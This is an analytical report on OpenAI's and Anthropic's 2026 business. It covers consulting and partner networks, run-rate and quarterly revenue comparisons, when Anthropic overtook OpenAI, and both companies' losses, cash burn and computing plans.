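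The Frontier pilots could also have added some revenue. But they involved existing customers, and OpenAI has published no evidence that they brought in large sums by February.

### OpenAI becomes a consulting firm

In May OpenAI announced its own consulting business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, a separate company that it controls and mostly owns (OpenAI, 2026). A group of 19 investment firms, consulting firms and other partners, led by the private equity firm TPG, is investing more than $4 billion in it.

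The Deployment Company first looks for where AI could be most valuable to a customer, then picks a few processes with the customer's managers. Its engineers build and test the systems on site. It got its first staff by acquiring Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists that had worked for Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. In July it agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

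The investors can also supply customers. They and the consulting partners back more than 2,000 businesses, and a private equity firm can encourage the companies it owns to hire the Deployment Company. These sales bring in real revenue, but they are weaker evidence of demand than sales to companies with no stake in the seller.

McKinsey and Capgemini are Frontier Alliance partners, but they have also invested in the Deployment Company, OpenAI's consulting arm, which does some of the same work as they do. If it takes a project from them, they still own part of the company that gets the work. Their clients worry that a consultant with a stake in OpenAI's consulting arm may not give neutral advice about whose models to buy.

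OpenAI says there is enough work for everyone and no single company can serve every customer. That is believable because the Deployment Company is still small. 赵 wrote that it was still choosing its first clients after the Northslope deal, and Jarvis put it at about 200 people in August. If each person brought in $500,000 a year, which is a guess, the total would be $100 million, or 0.2% of OpenAI's annualized revenue in the autumn.

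A parent company normally counts the revenue of a business it controls as its own, so one-time consulting fees from such a business could still inflate OpenAI's run rate slightly.

### More partners

On June 14 OpenAI (2026) opened a wider program, the OpenAI Partner Network, with $150 million in funding and a goal of 300,000 certified consultants by the end of the year. OpenAI didn't explain how it would spend the money. If all of it went to training, that would be $500 per consultant, enough for a short course but not for months of supervised work with customers.

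Colleen Kapase, who runs the program, said OpenAI was "not looking for quantity" in choosing partner firms, TechBriefly (2026) reported. That may be compatible with the goal of 300,000 people, because a few very large firms could supply most of the consultants. Kapase also told CRN that firms of 100 to 150 people that work only on AI had a place in the network (*OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners*).

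Partners move up through three tiers, Select, Advanced and Elite, based on their sales, technical skill and experience. BCG (2026) announced in July that it had reached Elite. OpenAI is also testing a program that gives some partners' specialists access to its engineers' methods, which could ease the shortage of forward deployed engineers.

IBM joined in August, agreeing with OpenAI to sell together and to develop products for banks, governments, telecommunications companies and retailers, according to IBM (2026). IBM also set up a consulting group for OpenAI's technology, with certified consultants and its own forward deployed teams (*OpenAI consulting services*, 2026).

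*IBM Validates OpenAI’s Push-Pull-Partner Enterprise Strategy*, from the research firm Forrester, reports that IBM will train its salespeople and commit to a sales target. It will also build OpenAI's tools into the software that 130,000 of its consultants use for client work. That makes IBM a large customer as well as a seller, and OpenAI could earn revenue from IBM's own use before any joint project is finished.

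Forrester advised buyers to expect separate contracts with IBM and OpenAI, and to be wary of buying OpenAI's technology through IBM. If IBM did resell it, OpenAI would have to choose whether to count the revenue gross or net, as it does with cloud partners.

By mid-September, OpenAI also had a new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, whose first major hire was Brian McCarthy of SpaceX as head of worldwide sales, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales*.

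### Anthropic does the same

Anthropic, which already sold mainly to businesses, took a similar approach. By June it had introduced a Claude Partner Network with a section for service firms, TechBriefly reported. It also formed a consulting company called Ode with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman.

Ode is part of a $1.5 billion venture whose other backers include Apollo, General Atlantic and Goldman Sachs, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The three lead partners are each putting in about $300 million. Like OpenAI's company, Ode started by buying a smaller firm, Fractional AI. Ode had about 160 engineers in August, not many fewer than the 200 people at OpenAI's Deployment Company, even though the latter had raised more than twice as much money.

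Ode's engineers are helping one customer, the Blackstone-owned maker of garage-door openers Chamberlain, build a "digital doorman" that uses cameras to announce packages and recognize familiar faces. Chamberlain now expects $500 million in annual revenue from this business by 2030, compared with at most $160 million before the project. These forecasts come from a company whose owner also backs Ode.

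Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has warned that AI developers are collecting their customers' data and will end up competing with them. Karp has a commercial interest in this warning because he sells Palantir as the alternative, but a bank still has good reason to ask what data a model's developer keeps. In August OpenAI previewed a way to detect misuse without retaining customer data, while Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of retention for its most capable models. Anthropic admitted that this could hurt sales but argued that it needed the data to catch attacks spread over many requests.

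### Signs of results

When it launched Frontier, OpenAI listed results from its earlier work with businesses. It said a manufacturer had cut a production planning job from six weeks to one day, and an energy company had raised output by up to 5%, adding more than $1 billion in revenue. OpenAI didn't name either company or explain how it had measured the results. The results also came before the alliances, so they don't show what the consulting firms added.

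Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Launches A Partner Network And Commits $150 Million* lists the customer examples named at the network's launch: Agilent with BCG, eBay with Artium, Paychex with Bain, and T-Mobile with Accenture. These examples are better evidence that partners were doing real work for customers, but they don't show how much those customers pay OpenAI or whether they would have bought its products anyway.

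In August, nearly six months after the original alliances began, Forrester called them a "vaguely defined, but cool sounding arrangement" that was "still a bit of a mystery to us". The criticism is fair, because the Partner Network's tiers give some idea of what OpenAI expects from partners in general but don't explain what the four firms promised in February or how they get paid. Forrester was more positive about the IBM deal, which it described as a sign that OpenAI's strategy was maturing. It suggested a good test, in which IBM's clients ask IBM for an improvement to an OpenAI product and see whether OpenAI soon plans to make it.

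OpenAI's enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter, according to 21世纪经济报道's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026), but the partners probably contributed only a little of that growth. The increase was roughly $12.5 billion in annualized revenue. To supply even a tenth of it through projects like the invented insurer's, the partners would have needed about 190 such projects in full daily use by the end of September. That is a lot for seven-month-old alliances and a Deployment Company that had only just begun choosing clients. Partners may have contributed more by selling seats and Codex, which customers can start using within days.

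Large projects that began in the spring would start to bring in substantial revenue only around the end of the year. OpenAI's run rate was flat in October and November, with no sign of that revenue yet, although it could have offset losses elsewhere.

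## OpenAI's growth compared with Anthropic's

In January and February 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue rose by $3.6 billion, from $21.4 billion to $25 billion, a compound rate of about 8% a month. Anthropic's rose by about $10 billion over the same two months, from about $9 billion to $19 billion, or about 45% a month.

The difference in growth was smaller over a full year, though still large. At the end of February, OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly 4 times its level of a year earlier and Anthropic's was about 14 times, The Information reported. Those multiples equal average growth of about 12% and 25% a month. So during the two-month comparison, OpenAI was growing more slowly than its average for the year, and Anthropic was growing unusually fast. Anthropic had grown more than tenfold a year for three years running, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026).

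In the same March column, Muppidi wrote that Anthropic might catch up with OpenAI "over the next year or so" if the trends continued. On the column's own figures, Anthropic would catch up sooner than that, in less than three months at the yearly growth rates or about four weeks at the two-month rates. Amodei had been bolder in December 2025, when he told Fortune (2026) that passing OpenAI within a year was "maybe even the most likely world", and Anthropic did so about four months later.

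### Why neither monthly rate was a good forecast

If OpenAI's annualized revenue grew 8% a month, compounding for twelve months, it would rise from $25 billion to about $64 billion by the end of February 2027. At 45% a month, Anthropic's would rise from $19 billion to $1.7 trillion over the same period.

The Anthropic forecast soon proved far too high. It implied about $380 billion by the end of October 2026, but the company reported $81 billion. The forecast was also very sensitive to rounding. Anthropic gave its run rate at the end of 2025 as "approximately $9 billion", which could mean anything from $8.5 billion to $9.5 billion. The forecast for February 2027 is $2.4 trillion with the lower starting figure and $1.2 trillion with the higher one.

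The OpenAI forecast looks much better, but only by luck. Growth of 8% a month from February gives $50 billion at the end of November, which is almost exactly what OpenAI reached. But it also gives $34 billion at the end of June, when the actual run rate was about $29 billion, and $43 billion at the end of September, when it was about $50 billion. OpenAI grew more slowly than forecast in the spring, faster in the summer and not at all in the autumn, and these errors had cancelled out by the end of November.

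People with far better information missed too. Around the start of June, Anthropic had told investors that its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. It exceeded $65 billion. (A company raising money has reason to promise less than it expects, so this may have been caution and not a real forecast.)

### Anthropic's run rate from July 2025 to October 2026

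Anthropic published most of these figures itself. The last two come from its IPO filings, as reported by Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. Ehsan calculated the September figure.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | $4 billion | The Next Web |
| End of December 2025 | about $9 billion | Anthropic, quoted by Willison |
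| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | Anthropic |
| End of February | above $19 billion | Unnamed source, in The Information |
| April 6 | above $30 billion | Anthropic, quoted by Willison |
| Earlier in May than the 28th | above $47 billion | Anthropic |
| End of July | above $65 billion | Unnamed source; also cited by Morningstar |
| September 30 | about $71 billion | Ehsan's calculation |
| October 31 | about $81 billion | Anthropic's filing, in Ehsan |

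The run rate grew by about 46% a month from the new year to April 6, then by roughly 40% a month until mid-May. Growth slowed to about 14% a month from mid-May to the end of July and to less than 5% a month in August and September, then returned to 14% in October. The spring and summer rates are approximate because "above $47 billion" could describe almost any day in May.

The table also suggests that Anthropic's 36% growth took longer than the two weeks reported in the March 4 story. At 45% a month, going from $14 billion to $19 billion takes about 25 days. The $14 billion figure was probably about a week old when Anthropic announced it, so the growth took more like three or four weeks, which is still extremely fast.

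### Why Anthropic grew faster

The usual explanation for the difference in growth is that the two companies sell to different customers. At the start of 2026, businesses brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue and 40% of OpenAI's. Businesses that pay by the token spend more as they use more, while subscribers pay a flat fee. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment research firm PitchBook, told Morningstar that Claude Code was the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth. Customers were also running more agents, each agent was taking more steps, and each task was using more tokens.

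Customer mix can explain some of the gap in growth in January and February, but not most of it. OpenAI's business revenue was about $8.6 billion at the end of 2025, and the whole company added only $3.6 billion over the next two months. Even if all of that had come from businesses, OpenAI's business revenue would have grown by 42%, compared with 111% for Anthropic's total revenue. So Anthropic was also growing much faster among business customers.

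Anthropic's IPO filings contain the best evidence on how those customers behave. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Sacra, which means that the customers it had a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much, with those who left counted as zero.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over the same year. If the 900% figure covers all its customers, roughly 70% of its revenue came from customers who were already paying a year earlier. This strongly supports the explanation. A company that sold only fixed monthly subscriptions couldn't come close to 900%, because even a subscriber who moved from OpenAI's $20 plan to its $200 plan would spend only ten times as much, and very few subscribers make that move.

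Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a small number of large customers. In the twelve months to September, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, up from just over 950 a year earlier, Ehsan reported. Together they supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 250 of them brought in at least $10 million each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

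The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who spent an average of $230 each over the year, almost the price of a year of ChatGPT Plus. This suggests that Anthropic's small customers are much like OpenAI's, although OpenAI has many more of them and Anthropic has the big accounts.

Spending per person shows the effect of coding agents. In the third quarter, people on Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organizations, who didn't use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month each. The top 5% of Claude Code users on the plan spent about 20 times as much, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Comparing the heaviest Claude Code users with the average non-user shows how high one programmer's bill can go, but it exaggerates the difference for a typical employee.

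Rolfes also cited data from Vercel, a company that helps developers build websites and gives them access to Claude. In Vercel's July figures, token use rose 59% and spending rose 37%, even though the average price per token fell 13.6%. Vercel's customers build software for a living, though, and may respond more strongly to a price cut than a bank or a hospital would.

Usage-based customers can also leave quickly. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models, so they can switch with little effort. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 23.9% of estimated spending there a couple of weeks after its release. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released nineteen days after GPT-6 Astra, took 33.4% in its fourth week. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, introduced in November, got only 5.9% at the same stage, 虎嗅网 reported. Large companies with contracts and security reviews switch more slowly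 than OpenRouter's users. Still, the figures suggest that business customers help a company grow only while they prefer its models.

OpenAI's third-quarter results support the same conclusion. Its enterprise revenue doubled in three months, after it released better models and cut prices, while Anthropic's total revenue grew by less than 50%.

### Quarterly revenue side by side

Recognized revenue is slower to arrive than run rates but easier to trust:

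| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Larger company's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | about $5.7 billion | $4.73 billion | OpenAI, by about $1 billion |
| Second | about $6.7 billion | $11.56 billion | Anthropic, by about $5 billion |
| Third | about $10 billion | $16.96 billion | Anthropic, by about $7 billion |
| Total | about $22.4 billion | $33.2 billion | Anthropic, by about $11 billion |

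Anthropic's figures come from its SEC filings, as Rijo and Ehsan reported them. OpenAI hasn't published any of its quarterly totals. It gave investors the third-quarter figure on a November 10 call and declined to comment on it publicly, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times. Dina wrote that The Information reported the figure first and that the Wall Street Journal also reported it.

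All three reports probably go back to OpenAI's presentation, and nobody outside can check the figure against accounts as they can with Anthropic's.

The third quarter is the only one of the three in which the companies grew at about the same rate. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter and Anthropic's rose 47%, compared with 18% and 144% in the second quarter. Anthropic still added more revenue in the third quarter, $5.4 billion compared with OpenAI's $3.3 billion, because it started from a larger base.

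### When did Anthropic overtake OpenAI?

People often state as a plain fact that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026. The claim depends on four others:

1. OpenAI's revenue was larger at the start of the year.
2. Anthropic's revenue was larger at some later date, on the same measure.
3. The change isn't just a result of how the companies count cloud sales.
4. Anthropic has stayed ahead.

OpenAI was still ahead in total revenue, whichever way it is counted, but it probably didn't stay ahead in sales to businesses for long. Businesses accounted for roughly 80% of Anthropic's run rate and 40% of OpenAI's. At the end of 2025, those shares came to about $7.2 billion for Anthropic and $8.6 billion for OpenAI. By the end of February, the same shares give $15 billion and $10 billion. By the companies' own accounting, then, Anthropic had passed OpenAI in business sales before The Information reported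 that OpenAI was still ahead overall. However, the shares are rounded, and counting the full price of Azure's sales of OpenAI's models would have put OpenAI back in front, with up to $18 billion.

Anthropic announced on April 6 that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion. Six days earlier, OpenAI had put its own revenue at $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. When the first-quarter results leaked in May, Anthropic's annualized revenue was nearly $45 billion and OpenAI's was roughly $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*.

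Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was doubtful for a few weeks. If both companies' revenue is counted gross, OpenAI could still have been ahead in early April, as Albergotti reported. But once Anthropic passed $47 billion in annualized revenue in May, OpenAI would have needed about $17 billion of uncounted cloud sales to match it. That is more than twice the upper limit that Albergotti's source gave, so the difference in accounting can't explain the gap.

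The fourth has held so far. Anthropic's lead shrank in late summer but never came close to disappearing.

The crossing date varies with the measure:

| Measure | When Anthropic passed OpenAI | How certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run rate from businesses, as each company counts | probably January 2026 | Depends on rounded shares of 80% and 40% |
| Run rate after all payments to partners | around mid-March | Estimate |
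| Run rate, as each company counts | second half of March | Certainly between the end of February and April 6 |
| Run rate, both net | around the end of March | Could be a few days into April |
| Run rate, both gross | probably April | No firm date possible |
| Quarterly revenue | second quarter | Firm |
| Revenue over the previous twelve months | probably July | Estimate |
| Calendar-year revenue | 2026 | Almost certain before the year ends |

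The March dates are based on the assumption that Anthropic grew steadily between its end-of-February and April figures, and that OpenAI grew between zero and 8% a month. If Anthropic's sales instead jumped on a single day, the dates could be off by a week or two. Because a run rate averages the previous four weeks, Anthropic's daily sales probably first passed OpenAI's about two weeks before its run rate did.

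The date Anthropic passed OpenAI on a gross basis is uncertain because the only available figure for Azure's sales of OpenAI models is an upper limit for the spring. If those sales were well below $10 billion a year, Anthropic could have passed OpenAI at the end of March on this measure too. If they were growing fast, Anthropic might not have passed OpenAI until early May.

The twelve-month comparison is slow to reflect Anthropic's growth because it includes so much of 2025, when OpenAI was far larger. In the twelve months to June 2026, Anthropic recorded $19.7 billion in revenue and OpenAI about $21 billion. The OpenAI figure is an estimate based on its total for 2025 and the year-on-year growth it reported for particular quarters. By then, Anthropic was selling so much more each month than OpenAI that it would have closed the gap within weeks.

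Anthropic had recorded $33.2 billion in revenue for the calendar year by the end of September, while OpenAI expected about $35 billion for all twelve months. At its October pace, Anthropic would have made up the difference in about eight days.

Late March is the best date for when Anthropic passed OpenAI by run rate. The second quarter is the best answer overall, because it rests on recognized revenue and holds up under any plausible adjustment. Counting Anthropic's revenue net would cut its second-quarter figure to about $10.7 billion, and adding Azure's sales at a rate of $10 billion a year would raise OpenAI's to $9.2 billion. Anthropic would still be ahead after both adjustments, although making both would be unfair to it.

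### Epoch AI's analysis of the two growth curves

Some of Anthropic's growth surely came from taking customers from OpenAI. To account for this, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, adds the two companies' revenues together, so a customer who switches from ChatGPT to Claude at the same price doesn't change the total.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Annualized growth was 3.1 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and 7.5 times in 2026 up to August. Their growth sped up, whereas companies normally grow more slowly as they get bigger. It is very rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue even to double it in a year.

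You and Bye considered two explanations for the acceleration. The first is that it was a temporary spurt that began when coding agents became good enough for serious work, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenAI had a similar spurt when ChatGPT and GPT-4 took its revenue from a few tens of millions of dollars a year to $1 billion in 2023, and its growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. The second is that each big improvement in the models opens up a new set of uses that customers take several years to adopt. Growth would then continue for as long as the improvements do.

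They didn't choose between the two, and noted that growth might already be slowing within 2026. The combined figure nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, but then took around four months to double again. They warned that the dates and figures were too uncertain to take such calculations literally. The $105 billion total adds an end-of-July figure for Anthropic to a mid-August one for OpenAI, and it counts cloud sales gross for one company and net for the other.

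Later figures suggest, at least for now, that the faster growth was a temporary spurt. At the end of October, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion and OpenAI's was still about $50 billion, for a total of $131 billion. That is 25% more than in August, a pace of about threefold a year, which is well under half the pace from January to August and slightly below that of 2024. Growth in combined quarterly revenue also slowed, from 75% in the second quarter to 48% in the third.

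Ten weeks is a short time, and threefold growth a year would still be extraordinary for companies of this size. If that growth continued for about six years, You and Bye pointed out, AI revenue would equal the size of today's world economy. They rightly called this a naive calculation and not a reasonable forecast, but it shows that growth has to slow at some point in those six years unless AI changes the whole economy.

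### Anthropic's slow summer

Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The slowdown was more abrupt than the quarterly figures show. Anthropic's run rate grew by about 14% a month until the end of July, then rose by only about $6 billion over the next two months. OpenAI's run rate rose by about $15 billion over the same two months, reducing Anthropic's lead from about $30 billion to $21 billion.

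Lower prices account for little of Anthropic's slowdown. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been 52% instead of 47%, assuming customers had bought just as much.

Competition is a better explanation. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had been through a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. People disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, some customers objected to Anthropic's data retention rules for Fable, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. The timing fits, since OpenAI cut its prices at the end of July and released Astra in September. 虎嗅网 reported that Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a widely used set of intelligence tests at 40% of the cost per task.

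Anthropic's biggest accounts may also have stopped growing. According to Sacra, its five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue over the first nine months of 2026 but only 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. If their share was the same in the first and second quarters, the top five spent only slightly more in the third quarter than in the second, while everyone else spent over 60% more. This is weak evidence, because the first-half split is a guess and the five largest customers may not have been the same companies in each period. It is consistent with a few very large buyers moving some of their work to OpenAI or using up their budgets.

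Mowshowitz expected Anthropic's growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and it did in October, when the run rate rose by $10 billion after Opus 5.5 had matched Fable 5.1 on most tasks at 40% of its API price. Growth could still slow despite October's rise. Ehsan noted that Anthropic warned in its filing that run-rate growth would slow, possibly sharply, and that holidays can move the figure.

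Bloomberg's November 10 story said OpenAI was accelerating while Anthropic slowed "somewhat". That was a fair summary of the third quarter but already out of date. By then, Anthropic had gained $10 billion since September and OpenAI almost nothing, and the lead was back to about $31 billion.

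## What the revenue figure leaves out: costs, losses and cash

OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and revenue of $13.07 billion. A full year of revenue at the February 2026 pace of $25 billion would have fallen $9 billion short of those costs, and the company's costs have kept rising since. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion on revenue of about $10 billion. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the same quarter.

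### From revenue to profit

An AI developer's first cost is the computing needed to answer users. Each reply takes time on expensive chips, so the cost rises with use, including use by people who don't pay. Accountants put this under cost of revenue, along with other costs of delivering the service. OpenAI's 20% payment to Microsoft probably belongs there too. Gross profit is revenue minus cost of revenue, and gross margin is gross profit as a percentage of revenue.

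The developer also has to pay for training its next model, for researchers and other staff, and for sales and marketing. If these costs exceed gross profit, the difference is the operating loss. Staff receive part of their pay in shares, which counts as a cost even though no cash leaves the company. Companies often also report an adjusted operating loss that excludes pay in shares.

Net loss also includes items outside the daily business, such as interest and changes in the value of the company's financing. Cash burn is how much more cash the company spends than it takes in, regardless of what the accounts record as a cost.

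These measures can differ widely, as in this invented developer's year:

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | $100 million |
| Computing to answer users | −$35 million |
| Share paid to a partner | −$20 million |
| **Gross profit** (a gross margin of 45%) | **$45 million** |
| Computing to train models | −$60 million |
| Staff pay in cash | −$30 million |
| Staff pay in stock | −$25 million |
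| Sales and marketing | −$20 million |
| **Operating loss** | **−$90 million** |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes | −$200 million |
| **Net loss** | **−$290 million** |

The adjusted operating loss is $65 million, because it leaves out the $25 million of stock pay. Suppose the company also paid $70 million in advance for next year's chips and received $15 million in advance from customers. Its cash burn is then $65 million plus $70 million minus $15 million, or $120 million.

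The $200 million charge comes from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can turn into shares. If investors lent $50 million and the company's success makes the shares they would get worth $250 million, the company owes them something worth $200 million more than before. It records that increase as a loss, although no money moves. The other shareholders do lose something, since they will own a smaller part of the company, but the charge doesn't show whether the business makes money.

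### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

The Financial Times verified the audited accounts that Ed Zitron obtained, according to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, listed the main lines:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
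| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

The widely quoted loss of about $21 billion is the operating loss. Research and development alone cost more than OpenAI's revenue. Gross margin rose from 28% to 43% in a year, so more of each dollar of sales was left to pay for research.

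About half of OpenAI's costs, $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft. Of this, $10.59 billion was recorded as research and development, which Zitron thinks was mostly for training models, and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue. The cost of revenue probably includes Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's revenue, because that share would be about $2.6 billion and OpenAI paid Microsoft only $527 million under sales and marketing. That would leave about $3.4 billion for running models on Microsoft's computers.

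Microsoft paid OpenAI much less, $303 million in 2025. If that was OpenAI's entire 20% share of Azure's sales of OpenAI's models, those sales were about $1.5 billion, far below the upper limit of $10 billion a year implied by Semafor's source in April 2026. This gap is a reason to treat the upper limit with caution, although Azure's sales may have grown quickly or the $303 million may cover only part of the share.

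The net loss was much larger than the operating loss. OpenAI recorded a $41.55 billion charge because its convertible financing and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) changed in value in the year it became a for-profit company. After interest and other items, the net loss was $60.35 billion. OpenAI then assigned $21.8 billion of that to outside owners of parts of the group, which left the $38.5 billion loss that many headlines reported. This step did not remove any costs, although Zitron described it that way. A parent company normally includes all of a subsidiary's losses and then shows how much belongs to the other owners.

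"Nearly 8X" compares this final net loss with 2024's. The operating loss grew 2.4-fold, while revenue grew 3.5-fold.

TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) rightly warned that the net loss was misleading, but put the loss without the accounting adjustment at about $8 billion. That figure can't be right, because the adjustment was not part of the $20.92 billion operating loss. Subtracting the adjustment from the full net loss leaves a loss of $18.8 billion.

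The $8 billion looks like OpenAI's cash burn for 2025. Reuters reported in February that OpenAI "spent $8 billion" that year, which must also mean cash burn, since total costs were $34 billion. So OpenAI's cash burn was $13 billion less than its operating loss. Stock-based pay probably accounts for much of the difference. Unpaid bills may also contribute, since OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at year-end.

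### Losses and cash in 2026

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, Dina reported, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of investor documents. As a share of revenue, the loss fell from 150% to 109%.

The $13.5 billion loss reported in early December is for the same quarter. According to 金融界, the adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of stock pay, and adding that back gives $13.5 billion. The larger figure is the better one to compare with the $20.92 billion loss for 2025, which is also a full operating loss. On that basis, OpenAI lost $1.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025 and $1.35 in the third quarter of 2026.

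Cash burn has risen faster. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, up from the $25 billion it forecast in February, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a Chinese summary of The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The Information reported that spending had accelerated sharply in the second half. OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves $41.3 billion for the other three, or nearly $14 billion a quarter. That is more than the adjusted operating loss in either the second or the third quarter, whereas in 2025 cash burn was smaller than the loss. 杨 attributes the increase mainly to large computing contracts and hardware development, including a custom chip called Jalapeno and a consumer device.

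OpenAI now expects 2026 revenue of $35 billion, about 16% more than it had forecast earlier, so weak sales don't explain the overrun. If that earlier forecast also dates from February, planned cash spending for the year rose from roughly $55 billion to $80 billion.

OpenAI held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, 杨 wrote, while a source told Forlini in December that OpenAI had $130 billion "on its balance sheet". The second figure may include investments that the first excludes. Both are plausible, since OpenAI began the year with nearly $25 billion in cash and closed a $122 billion funding round in March.

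OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027 while its revenue triples to about $105 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). That is a demanding revenue target after a flat autumn. If OpenAI's run rate is $50 billion at the end of 2026, it would have to grow by 11% or 12% a month throughout 2027, about as fast as in 2025, and finish the year at roughly $180 billion.

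### OpenAI's computing plans

Most of the future spending is for computing. OpenAI changed its published or reported plans several times in 2026:

| Plan | Amount | Revenue expected in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before February 2026 | more than $1.4 trillion "in the coming years" | not reported |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion through 2030 | more than $280 billion |
| July 2026, reported that month | $750 billion through 2030 | not reported |
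| July 2026 presentation, reported in September | about $856 billion through 2030 | $350 billion |

The first two rows come from Ghaffary (2026), *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. The $1.4 trillion figure had no stated end date and may have covered many more years than the $600 billion figure, so the cut may be smaller than it appears. Rochefort (2026), *OpenAI flambe*, reported the increase to $750 billion and wrote that the amount was causing unease even inside OpenAI.

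The $856 billion figure comes from *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. Stan cautioned that the February figure covered only computing, while the July presentation also included infrastructure, so part of the 43% increase may come from the change in definition.

To reach $280 billion in 2030, more than 21 times the 2025 figure, revenue would have to grow about 85% a year for five years. The July plan requires revenue to grow nearly tenfold from 2026 to 2030. If it grew at a constant rate, OpenAI would take in about $760 billion over those five calendar years. If it first reached $105 billion in 2027, as OpenAI now forecasts, the total would be about $880 billion. Either way, the $856 billion plan would use up roughly all of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, before it paid its staff or Microsoft's share.

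Even so, the July presentation forecast a total cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, less than the $305 billion OpenAI had projected in May. Stan attributes the lower figure to partners financing much of the construction. A partner can borrow to build a data center and charge OpenAI to use it. This keeps the construction cost out of OpenAI's cash burn at first, but OpenAI has to pay for the capacity over many years.

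If the $278 billion total still holds, the $85 billion expected for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 through 2030. OpenAI would have perhaps $45 billion to $75 billion of its present cash left at the end of 2027, so it would need well over $100 billion more from investors or lenders.

### Anthropic's filed accounts

Anthropic's accounts are a useful comparison because they come from its IPO filings. It had a net loss of $42 billion in 2025 on revenue of less than $4.6 billion. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which summarizes Reuters' reports on the draft filing, attributes about $34 billion of that loss to an accounting charge for financing that could turn into shares. The operating loss was $8.06 billion.

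The charge was even larger in 2026. It made up $94 billion of the $104 billion Anthropic lost in the first nine months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The notes became more expensive for Anthropic because investors thought the company was worth more.

The third quarter shows how much the choice of measure matters:

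| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | about $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Operating result | loss of $13.5 billion | loss of $567 million |
| Net result | not reported | loss of $23.3 billion |
| Cash flow | not reported | $2.6 billion coming in |

Anthropic's adjusted profit is calculated from its adjusted margin of 15%, and the two companies may not make the same adjustments. Anthropic had a very large net loss that quarter, but it brought in enough cash to cover its spending. The operating result is the best single comparison because it includes stock pay but leaves out the charge on the notes. Landymore noted that OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was larger than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding.

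Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter but then returned to a loss. Nolan reported that the company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its results therefore depend heavily on computing costs, even though it is the leaner company.

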